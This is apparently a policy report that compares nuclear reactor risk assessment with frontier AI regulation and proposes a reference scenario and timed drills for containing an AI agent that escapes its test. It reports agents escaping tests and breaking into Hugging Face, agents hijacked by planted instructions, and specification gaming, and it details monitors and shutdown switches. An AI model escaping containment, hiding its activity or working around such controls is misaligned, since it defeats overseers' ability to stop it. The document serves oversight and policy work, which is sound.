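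The reviewers added that no analyst can prove that a set of trees is complete, but can at most show with reasonable assurance that the missing sequences contribute little. They were unconvinced by the Reactor Safety Study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed almost nothing to the total. They also complained that the study was so hard to follow that outside experts could barely check its calculations.

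The NRC (1979) accepted these findings in January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, stated that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable, and ordered that the Lewis report accompany every copy of the study sent out from then on. It still supported wider use of PRA and allowed its staff to use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs. However, it barred them from using PRA to estimate absolute failure probabilities for a plant's subsystems without adequate data, and from making the study's probabilities the main basis for a regulatory decision. Ten weeks later, the Three Mile Island accident followed the pattern of small leak and human error that the study had identified.

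The nuclear industry thought Lewis's group had been too harsh. A consultant's report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, compared the group's conclusions with those of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body. It argued that the study's average core-melt frequency was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than 4 times too low. But even this defence of the study put its error bars at 13 times too small.

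One of the reviewers, the physicist Frank von Hippel, added a dissenting footnote to the group's endorsement of the method. He doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to show, with high confidence, that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove. Experience could not prove much at the time. For example, 400 reactor-years without a core melt gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1 in 130 per reactor-year. The study relied on its model to reach a figure of 1 in 20,000, which is about 150 times lower.

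### Safety goals and the core-damage benchmark

In 1986 the NRC set two safety goals for reactors. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people within ten miles. About 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the first goal allowed an added risk of 1 in 2 million per year. About 1 in 500 died of cancer each year, so the second allowed 1 in 500,000.

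To check a plant against these goals, an analyst has to model an accident from the first equipment failure through fuel melting, containment performance, the spread of radioactive material by wind, and evacuation to the number of deaths. Regulators usually stop at core damage and compare its estimated frequency with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met this benchmark would have about one core damage accident per century.

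Neither the goals nor the benchmark is a legal limit on an individual plant. The NRC says it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. Its staff use the numbers to decide whether a new requirement is worth its cost, whether an owner may change a plant or postpone a repair, and which equipment most needs inspection. The design-basis accidents still apply. The NRC also tried to correct the poor checking that Lewis's group had criticised. In 1989 it published a draft successor to the Reactor Safety Study, covering five plants, and then commissioned a formal peer review of the draft's methods and conclusions.

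A later decision shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a low risk estimate. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the metal nozzles on top of some reactor vessels. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wanted to postpone an inspection and used its PRA to argue that waiting would add little risk. The NRC agreed to a shorter delay, based on an estimate that this would raise the probability of core damage by about 5 in a million, which was within its guidelines. When workers inspected the vessel in early 2002, they found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the thick steel of its lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

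NRC analysts later put the probability of core damage while the hole existed at about 6 in 1,000, or 1,200 times the earlier figure. The two estimates cover different lengths of time, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the error. The error arose because the analysis the NRC had relied on left out the corrosion, not because it used a slightly wrong pump failure rate.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

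If PRA measures something real, different analysts should get similar answers for the same plant. The European Union funded a test of this, the ASSURANCE project, between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven experienced teams from six countries analysed the same ammonia store, which had a ship terminal, a pipeline, a truck station and a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes. The teams visited the site together and worked from the same documents. Six used probabilities, and one used a deterministic method.

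In the first round, the six probabilistic teams' estimates for the same failure differed by a factor of up to about 25,000. Much of the disagreement had mundane causes, such as one team assuming 10 metres of pipe where another assumed 966. Some teams also forgot that a pipe used for only a few hours a year has less time to burst while full. The coordinators then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again.

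| Failure | Lowest second-round estimate | Highest second-round estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe from ship to refrigerated tank breaks | Once in 1.25 million years | Once in 220,000 years | 6 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | Once in 77,000 years | Once in 125 years | 615 |
| Tank on a truck bursts | Once in 670 million years | Once in 210,000 years | 3,100 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 480 years | 14,000 |

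Lauridsen and colleagues say that most of the remaining differences were within a factor of 10 to 100, which is true for the pipes but understates some of the other differences. They traced the largest gap to one team that had thought harder than the rest and considered four ways a truck's unloading arm could fail, including a driver moving off too early and a badly fitted joint. Databases covered only one of the four, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses largely determined its result. The other teams agreed more closely, partly because they had left out possible causes.

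The teams also estimated how far a dangerous cloud of ammonia would travel, which both probabilistic and deterministic analysts need to know. For a burst pressurised tank, their estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill about 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. Some of the spread came from the wording of the scenarios. When asked about a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once, others assumed that the outer concrete wall held the liquid in, and one assumed that 40% of the roof broke. A regulator who fixes a scenario therefore avoids the argument about frequency but can still get very different estimates of harm, especially if the scenario is loosely worded.

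The spread did not matter for some decisions, because a threshold can work with poor estimates if the plant is far enough from it. The coordinators had invented a dense population around the store. The Dutch limit on accidents with many victims allowed at most 10 deaths from an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. The teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths, so they all found that the plant exceeded the limit.

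### Predicted and observed core melts

Reactor accidents offer a direct check on the prediction of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The journal article *WASH-1400* (1981) was an early attempt to compare the study's predictions with the operating record of commercial reactors. It cites EPRI's conclusion that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated", which was the claim Lewis's group had made. The record was still short then, but by 2026 commercial reactors worldwide had run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to expect about one core melt at the study's rate.

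There have been five at large commercial plants: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. People disagree about how to count them, and the choice changes what the record appears to show. The last column of this table gives the probability of seeing at least that many events by chance if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 and the events were independent.

| What to count | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year | Probability by chance |
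|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents worldwide, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Accidents worldwide, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| Accidents in the United States (about 5,000 reactor-years) | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

Some people count the three Fukushima meltdowns separately because the study predicted a rate per reactor. But one tsunami caused all three, so treating them as independent events exaggerates the evidence against the study. Some leave out Chernobyl, arguing that its Soviet design had little in common with the plants that Rasmussen's team modelled. This is a fair argument when testing the study, but it is much less relevant to estimating how often reactors melt.

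The accident rate also depends on which years and which accidents the count includes. Stopping just after Fukushima, at about 14,500 reactor-years, gives one accident in 4,800 reactor-years instead of one in 6,700. Adding smaller partial melts, such as those at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1980, would also raise the rate. Owners changed their plants after each major accident, so the seventy-year average may overstate the risk from a reactor running today.

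All the observed rates in the table are 2 to 5 times higher than the prediction. The study probably underestimated the accident rate for the world's reactors as a whole, though three accidents are too few to show by how much. The consultant's claim that the prediction was 12 times too high fits the record even less well. If the true rate were 1 in 240,000, the probability of even two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 0.3%.

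### Whether the ranking survives when the total does not

Defenders of PRA often reply that a plant owner mostly needs to know which weakness to fix first, not the total risk. A comparison can be right even when both numbers are wrong. If an analyst overestimates the frequency of an initiating event by a factor of ten, the estimate for every sequence that starts with it is ten times too high, but the ranking of those sequences stays the same.

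The ammonia store supports this argument well. In the second round, all six probabilistic teams ranked the failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most frequent event, although their estimates of its frequency differed by a factor of 615. Any of the teams would have told an owner the same thing about where leaks were most likely to start. But a regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 years for that failure would have rejected the plant on four of the analyses and approved it on the other two.

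The teams agreed much less further down the list. Some ranked the truck's unloading arm second, while one ranked it eighth out of ten. The teams also ranked the failures only by frequency, and the owner would need the cloud distances, which are uncertain, to rank them by harm.

The deterministic team fared worse on this test. It judged how likely a failure was by counting the independent things that had to go wrong. It counted four for the ship's unloading arm and so classed the arm's failure as highly improbable, although the other six teams rated it the most frequent of all. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers ignores how strong each one is.

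The Reactor Safety Study has a mixed record. It was right to rank small leaks, transients and human error above the large pipe break. In later reviews of past events, the NRC identified two especially close calls in the 1970s besides Three Mile Island. One was a transient, as the study would have led people to expect. It happened at Rancho Seco in California in 1978, when someone dropped a light bulb into an instrument panel and the short circuit stopped the flow of water to the boilers. The other was the Browns Ferry fire, a kind of accident to which the study had given almost no weight. Lewis's group also found in 1978 that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave enough priority to the accidents at the top of the study's list.

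An error changes the ranking when it affects some sequences and not others. Common causes and missing sequences can distort the ranking as easily as the total. In the invented plant, an analyst who assumes independent failures would recommend a third pump, which appears to make the accident 100 times rarer. When the model includes the shared maintenance mistake, the third pump lowers the frequency by about 7%, while better instructions that halve the chance of that mistake lower it by 46%. At Davis-Besse, the corrosion could not appear in the ranking because nobody had put it in the model. So a ranking is most useful for comparing failures that analysts already understand about equally well.

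### Certification without probabilities

The US Navy certifies submarines under its SUBSAFE programme without probability estimates, because nobody can verify such estimates. It created the programme after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, engineers begin much as a nuclear analyst would, by listing hazards and drawing fault and event trees that lead to the loss of the submarine. But instead of estimating likelihoods, they must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence for each requirement, such as test records for a piece of steel or a measurement of the hull's strength at a given depth. The Navy does not certify a submarine without that evidence, however skilled the people who did the work. It also divides responsibility for design, materials and testing among separate groups so that each can check the others.

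Lewis's group had made a similar recommendation for reactors. It said that analysts with too little data could still use the trees to work out how accidents might happen, and should state the limits of their knowledge instead of inventing figures.

The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. That record doesn't show that leaving out probabilities made submarines safer, since the programme also made inspection and record-keeping much stricter. SUBSAFE also covers only flooding, and inspectors can test most of what matters for it. They could not test whether a reactor meets a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Confirming that rate from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years from reactors of the same kind, which is more than all the world's commercial reactors have run so far.

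## What current AI rules fix and what they leave to developers

A regulator of frontier AI has to decide, or let someone else decide, which kinds of harm matter, which failures to study, how to test for them, how likely they are and how much risk to accept. The main rules in Europe and the United States fix the kinds of harm and leave most of the rest to developers.

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. At the federal level, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 under which agencies measure how good models are at cyber attacks.

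| Decision | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois | Federal executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | The Code names four, and the developer looks for others | The legislature defines catastrophic risk | The president chose cyber attacks |
| Failure scenarios | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| Tests | Developer, usually with outside evaluators as well | Developer | Federal agencies, in secret |
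| Likelihood of harm | Developer, in numbers or in words | Developer, if anyone | Nobody |
| Acceptable level of risk | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | Binding | Voluntary for developers |

None of these rules contains a reference failure scenario, though two of them contain parts of one.

### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does so. A company can meet those duties by following the Code or in some other way. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

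That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Developers write their own scenarios under Measure 2.2, which obliges signatories to "develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail". For loss of control, one company might write a single page about an agent that escapes its sandbox during the working day, while another might write a dozen scenarios, including one in which hundreds of agents escape at night and share stolen passwords. The Code sets no minimum number or level of detail, so a regulator who thought the single page inadequate would first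 have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

The choice of scenario also affects the tests. Developers design their own capability evaluations, which must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the attackers in their scenario could. A scenario about amateurs therefore sets a lower minimum than one about a professional team, although testers must also use the best available techniques. The Code also requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

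Under Measure 3.3, signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", and under Measure 3.4 they must "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate does not have to contain a number. The Code's examples of acceptable formats include the word "moderate" and the pair "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Readers could see how widely the six ammonia store teams disagreed because the teams used numbers, and would have missed the disagreement if all six had written "unlikely".

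Commitment 4 leaves the decision about acceptable risk to developers as well. Signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria", and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under those criteria. For the four named risks, the criteria must include risk tiers, which are levels of measurable model capability. A developer might define these tiers for cyber attacks:

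1. The model helps a skilled hacker work faster.
2. The model can break into a poorly defended network on its own.
3. The model can break into a well-defended network, such as a bank's, on its own.

The developer must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a template with sample wording for such tiers. Developers can change this wording because the Code prescribes none.

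The Code requires at least one tier above the model's current level. When a model reaches the top tier, the developer must add a higher one, and may continue if it can justify its safeguards. By contrast, a reactor owner whose fuel cladding would exceed 2,200°F can't respond by adding a higher limit. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later gains in capability and people getting around safeguards, but it gives no figure comparable to the 20% that reactor owners traditionally add to decay heat.

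Developers must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. A developer at the second tier might report a 60% chance of reaching the third within a year. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, receives the unredacted document within five business days of the developer's final approval. It could therefore learn of a new kind of failure in time to prepare for it. However, a developer that expects an early date to bring more scrutiny has a reason to forecast a later one.

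The Code comes closest to a fixed scenario in its rules on model theft. Signatories must protect their models against several kinds of attacker, and the Code describes one of them in detail, a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group has major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. A security engineer can plan against it, much as nuclear plant operators plan against a reference attacker called the design-basis threat. But the Code has no measurable acceptance criterion for the attack. It lists protections, such as encryption and frequent mock attacks, and requires the security team to respond "in a timely and effective manner", which is much harder to enforce than a limit such as ten minutes.

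The drafters had reasons to leave so much open. The Code describes finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and its drafting chairs wanted regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. At the time, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus were among the most advanced models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that about a year later, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models worked together during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A scenario written in 2025 would probably have featured a single agent. It might still have helped, because staff who had practised cutting off one agent within minutes would have been better prepared to stop a large group.

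### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes questions about safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. In early November the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. It also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Henna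 Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO and other reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

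Both companies had signed a Code that names loss of control as a risk, but it did not require either of them to show that it could detect and stop, within a fixed time, an agent that had escaped from a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also disagree about how far the AI Act applies in these cases. The Act exempts some research, although Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A regulator who wrote an escape scenario could state that it applies to testing before release, but only if the underlying law allowed that.

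Several civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results. Checking claims would take more staff, as would writing failure scenarios centrally. The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office when enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Code's drafting chairs had called for a safety unit of 100 and warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier AI development.

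### Three state laws and a definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Each large developer must write, publish and follow its own plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. Brookings estimates that this duty applies to about five to eight companies.

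*California SB 53* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The law also requires that the harm come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Goodwin (2025) summarizes these as helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control.

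New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The state then rewrote the act to resemble California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day, though its duties to write a framework and pay for audits begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized".

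A definition of catastrophic harm describes an outcome to avoid rather than a failure to withstand, so it is not a reference failure scenario. In Kaplan and Garrick's notation, California's definition sets a minimum for the damage *x* and limits the scenario *s* to a few broad kinds of conduct. The words "foreseeable and material" limit the probability *p* only loosely, without a number. Thousands of different scenarios could meet the definition. To write a reference failure scenario, a regulator would describe one *s* in detail, such as an agent that has left its sandbox at 3 a.m. with an administrator's password, and then set a measurable limit for the company to meet.

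Suppose the AEC had told reactor owners in the 1960s to consider any accident that could kill more than 50 people. Each owner would have had to decide whether that meant a broken pipe, a fire or a flood, and no engineer could have sized a pump from the number 50. Engineers could size pumps once regulators specified the largest pipe break, a lost grid connection and one failed component.

The definition is still useful for deciding which dangers a developer's plan must cover. But an outcome threshold gives developers little reason to study failures that do limited damage, and these can be the best guide to what to prepare for. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse, for example, harmed nobody but foreshadowed the accident at Three Mile Island. Developers will have to report some such failures to the states. In Illinois they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours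 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Reporting informs the state but does not require other developers to show that they could handle the same failure.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

 

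Each developer writes its own plan, including what Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the "thresholds used by developers" to identify dangerous capabilities. If a company has faithfully followed weak thresholds, an auditor may have to report that it complied. The NRC's 1988 search for vulnerabilities had the same problem, because reactor owners could define "vulnerability" for themselves.

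Developers in Illinois may also be able to meet some state duties by following federal rules that the state recognises as at least as strict. Wilson Sonsini point out that a federal standard would have to match the state's requirements for risk assessment, independent audits and incident reporting. A federal escape drill alone would therefore not be enough.

### A secret benchmark and a government test

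The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order creates no licensing requirement.

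The government chooses the danger, writes the test and sets the threshold, so the benchmark has more fixed parts than the European or state rules. But it measures how dangerous a model could be, not whether its developer could contain it. Similarly, regulators have good reason to look harder at a reactor with a higher heat output, but that output doesn't show whether the emergency pumps work. Two companies with equally capable models would get the same result on the benchmark even if only one of them could stop an escaped agent.

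Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to game, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have not seen, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classification gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. A reference failure scenario, by contrast, has to be disclosed at least to the companies concerned, because they are meant to prepare for it.

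The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and also studies models that anyone can download. One of its tests is closer to a reference failure scenario than a capability benchmark is. In an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could divert AI agents from their users' tasks. It assumed that the instructions had already reached the agent and measured how often the agent obeyed them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on the American models in the comparison.

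CAISI could compare the companies directly because it gave all their models the same kind of attack. But it set no acceptance criterion, and no developer had to change anything after a poor result. The test covered only the models' behaviour, so a regulator who wanted to know whether a company could cope with a hijacked agent would also have to test its monitoring and staff.

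## Writing a reference failure scenario for AI

Neither CAISI's hijacking test nor the European Code's description of a model thief sets a measurable limit for developers to meet. To turn either into a reference failure scenario, a regulator would have to specify six things. The large pipe break can serve as a pattern for the first five.

| What to specify | Large pipe break | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
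| Starting event | The largest cooling pipe breaks | An agent under test reaches outside systems |
| Safeguards assumed to have failed | The grid connection and the worst single component | The main barrier and one further safeguard |
| The model's assumed capability | Assumed heat: about 22% more decay heat than the standard figure | At least that of the developer's best model |
| Acceptance criteria | Five limits, including 2,200°F for the cladding | Time limits for noticing and stopping the agent |
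| Evidence | Calculations that the regulator can examine | Records of drills and repeated automatic tests |
| Date of revision | None | A fixed date, with triggers for an earlier one |

A starting event works best if it describes a result and leaves the cause open. "The agent can exchange data with computers outside the test" covers a wrong network setting, a stolen password and an employee's mistake. The American rule written after Fukushima likewise requires nuclear plant owners to assume a loss of power, whatever the cause. If a regulator named one route out of the sandbox, developers would close that route and could then argue that the scenario no longer applied.

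The regulator also has to decide which safeguards still work in the scenario. If they have all failed, no developer can pass and the drill teaches nothing. If only the sandbox has failed, a developer can pass by relying on one good monitor. A compromise based on the nuclear single-failure rule would be to assume that the developer's most important remaining safeguard has failed too. Several AI monitors built on the same model should count as one safeguard, because one weakness could make them all fail.

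A fixed description of what the agent can do would soon be out of date. Reactor owners start their accident analysis from 102% of their plant's licensed power. A developer could similarly start from its most capable model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and add a margin. The regulator should also list what the agent has access to, such as passwords, network connections and the means to start copies of itself. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends concentrating on such external factors for now, because methods based on a model's capabilities are not yet mature enough to support systematic regulation. It is far easier for an inspector to find out which passwords an agent could read than what it would do with them.

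A regulator could borrow aviation's approach to evidence. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing scheme for AI based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. While a model is in training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for its release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that it meets each one. The paper lists writing comprehensive requirements and designing reliable experiments among the scheme's five main difficulties. A regulator who only wants to ensure that developers can handle a particular failure doesn't need a comprehensive list, but still needs reliable experiments.

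### What existing tests and standards provide

The nearest existing practice is the cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to break into. Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started building its own ranges because public hacking puzzles were too simple and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. One of its ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company. It has about 20 computers in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

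AISI reported in April 2026 that a model had completed all 32 steps for the first time. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI published higher scores for both models in May. In December it reported results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in.

| Range | Model | Result | When reported |
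|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | No completions, 16 steps on average | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs, 22 steps on average | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 runs, later 3 of 10 | By May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No completions | December 2026 |
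| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | December 2026 |

Ten runs are too few to rank models that perform similarly. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still beat the older by three or more completions about 13% of the time. But the newer version also completed an industrial range called "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, so some of the improvement was probably real. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is far too large to be due to chance.

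These results show what a model can do to a network, but they don't show whether the model's developer could stop it. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an intrusion, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

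A regulator could turn such a range into a containment test by adding the defenders it lacks. The developer's own staff and monitors would watch the range, and the examiner would measure how long they took to notice the agent and cut it off. The score would then reflect the company's performance as well as the model's.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, follows a different pattern. It sets out five levels of security against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that a developer produces by training and that a thief would need to run the model. Each level is defined by the attacker that the developer could probably withstand. At level one, the attacker is an amateur. At level three, it is a team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, much like the attacker in the European Code. At level five,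 it is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

This approach leaves developers free to choose their protections, and the levels don't go out of date when someone invents a new way to break in. But evidence is harder to get at the higher levels. A regulator could test a company's level-three defences by hiring ten professionals to attack it for a few months, but nobody could stage the level-five attack, so an assessor would have to judge those defences by inspecting them.

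### An illustration: an agent reaches outside systems

The following scenario is an illustration, and its numbers show only how a regulator might reason. The developer must assume that:

1. At 3 a.m. on a public holiday, an agent taking a hacking test gains the ability to exchange data with computers outside the test. The developer does not know how.
2. The developer's most useful monitor raises no alarm, and neither does any other monitor built on the same underlying model.
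3. The agent is as capable as the developer's best model and does not refuse harmful tasks. It has one administrator's password and can start 1,000 copies of itself, somewhat more than the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026.
4. The agents look for outside servers to break into and try to hide what they are doing.

The developer passes if it meets four limits, all counted from the agent's first outside connection:

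- Someone, or some automatic system, notices within 10 minutes.
- Every copy of the agent has stopped within 15 minutes.
- Every password that the agent could have read is useless within 30 minutes.
- The developer has identified every outside system that the agents contacted, and warned the owners, within 60 minutes.

The 30-minute limit comes from an estimate of how fast such an agent could do serious damage. If *T* is the time it needs and *m* is a safety margin, the developer must satisfy

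*t*(notice) + *t*(stop) + *t*(cancel passwords) ≤ *T* / *m*

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 318 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Dividing that time by a margin of ten gives the developer about 32 minutes, which the regulator rounds down to 30 and splits into 10, 5 and 15 minutes.

The choice of *T* is debatable. AISI unintentionally gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, so an agent starting from outside might need longer. But Infosecurity Magazine reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and an agent could delete a database long before it controlled a whole network. The margin of ten has to cover these differences, and nobody has measured whether it does.

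The margin also has to allow for the next model being faster. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4. A regulator applying the same margin of ten to the older model's median would have allowed developers about 4 hours and 16 minutes. The newer model's fastest run took about an hour longer than that, so little of the margin would have remained.

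This scenario would give developers several duties, and the first would be to run two kinds of test. Capability tests would show whether their best model had outgrown the assumptions behind the limits, for instance by taking over a network in one hour instead of five. Containment tests would show whether the cut-off worked. A developer can run an automatic cut-off hundreds of times, and 300 successes in a row would show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time under the same conditions. Staff drills are too disruptive to repeat that often. Even ten perfect drills would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, so drills are better for finding practical faults, such as a wrong phone number, than for measuring reliability.

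The developer's monitoring could not depend on a single system or on office hours. Because the best monitor has failed, the developer needs a second one that works differently, such as a simple alarm on any connection to an address that the test doesn't use. That alarm would work even if nobody understood what the agent was trying to do.

If noticing the agent takes the full ten minutes, shutdown must take no more than five. This leaves no time to wake a senior manager for permission, so whoever is on call needs the authority to stop any test, however expensive. The switch must also work from outside the network that the agent can reach, because an agent with an administrator's password might otherwise disable it. A developer that could not staff the night shift would need an automatic cut-off, which would sometimes stop a harmless test. The regulator could make this less disruptive by accepting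 a pause that preserves the agents' work.

The last two limits create the duty to keep records. Staff need a list of every password the agent could have read so that they can cancel them all, and a log of its connections so that they can warn the owners of outside systems. Both records must be stored where the agent cannot alter them. An examiner could check the log by contacting a few outside servers during the drill, without telling the developer which ones, and comparing them with the developer's list afterwards.

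A developer that has an hour to notify the owners must prepare the message and choose a sender before anything goes wrong. The log will often contain only an address, so staff also need a way to reach the company hosting it. Illinois allows developers 24 to 72 hours to report an incident to the state. That may be enough time for an official who wants to understand what happened, but the owner of a server under attack needs the information much sooner.

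### Proof of safety and minimum requirements

Touzet and colleagues give three reasons why regulators cannot yet rely on fixed accident scenarios for advanced AI. General-purpose models have many uses and acquire abilities their developers did not foresee, so nobody can write a list of accidents that stays complete. Models can also find ways around safety rules, sometimes by following the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. Finally, nobody can safely stage some of the worst failures, such as a permanent loss of control, or say with confidence which measurements would warn of them.

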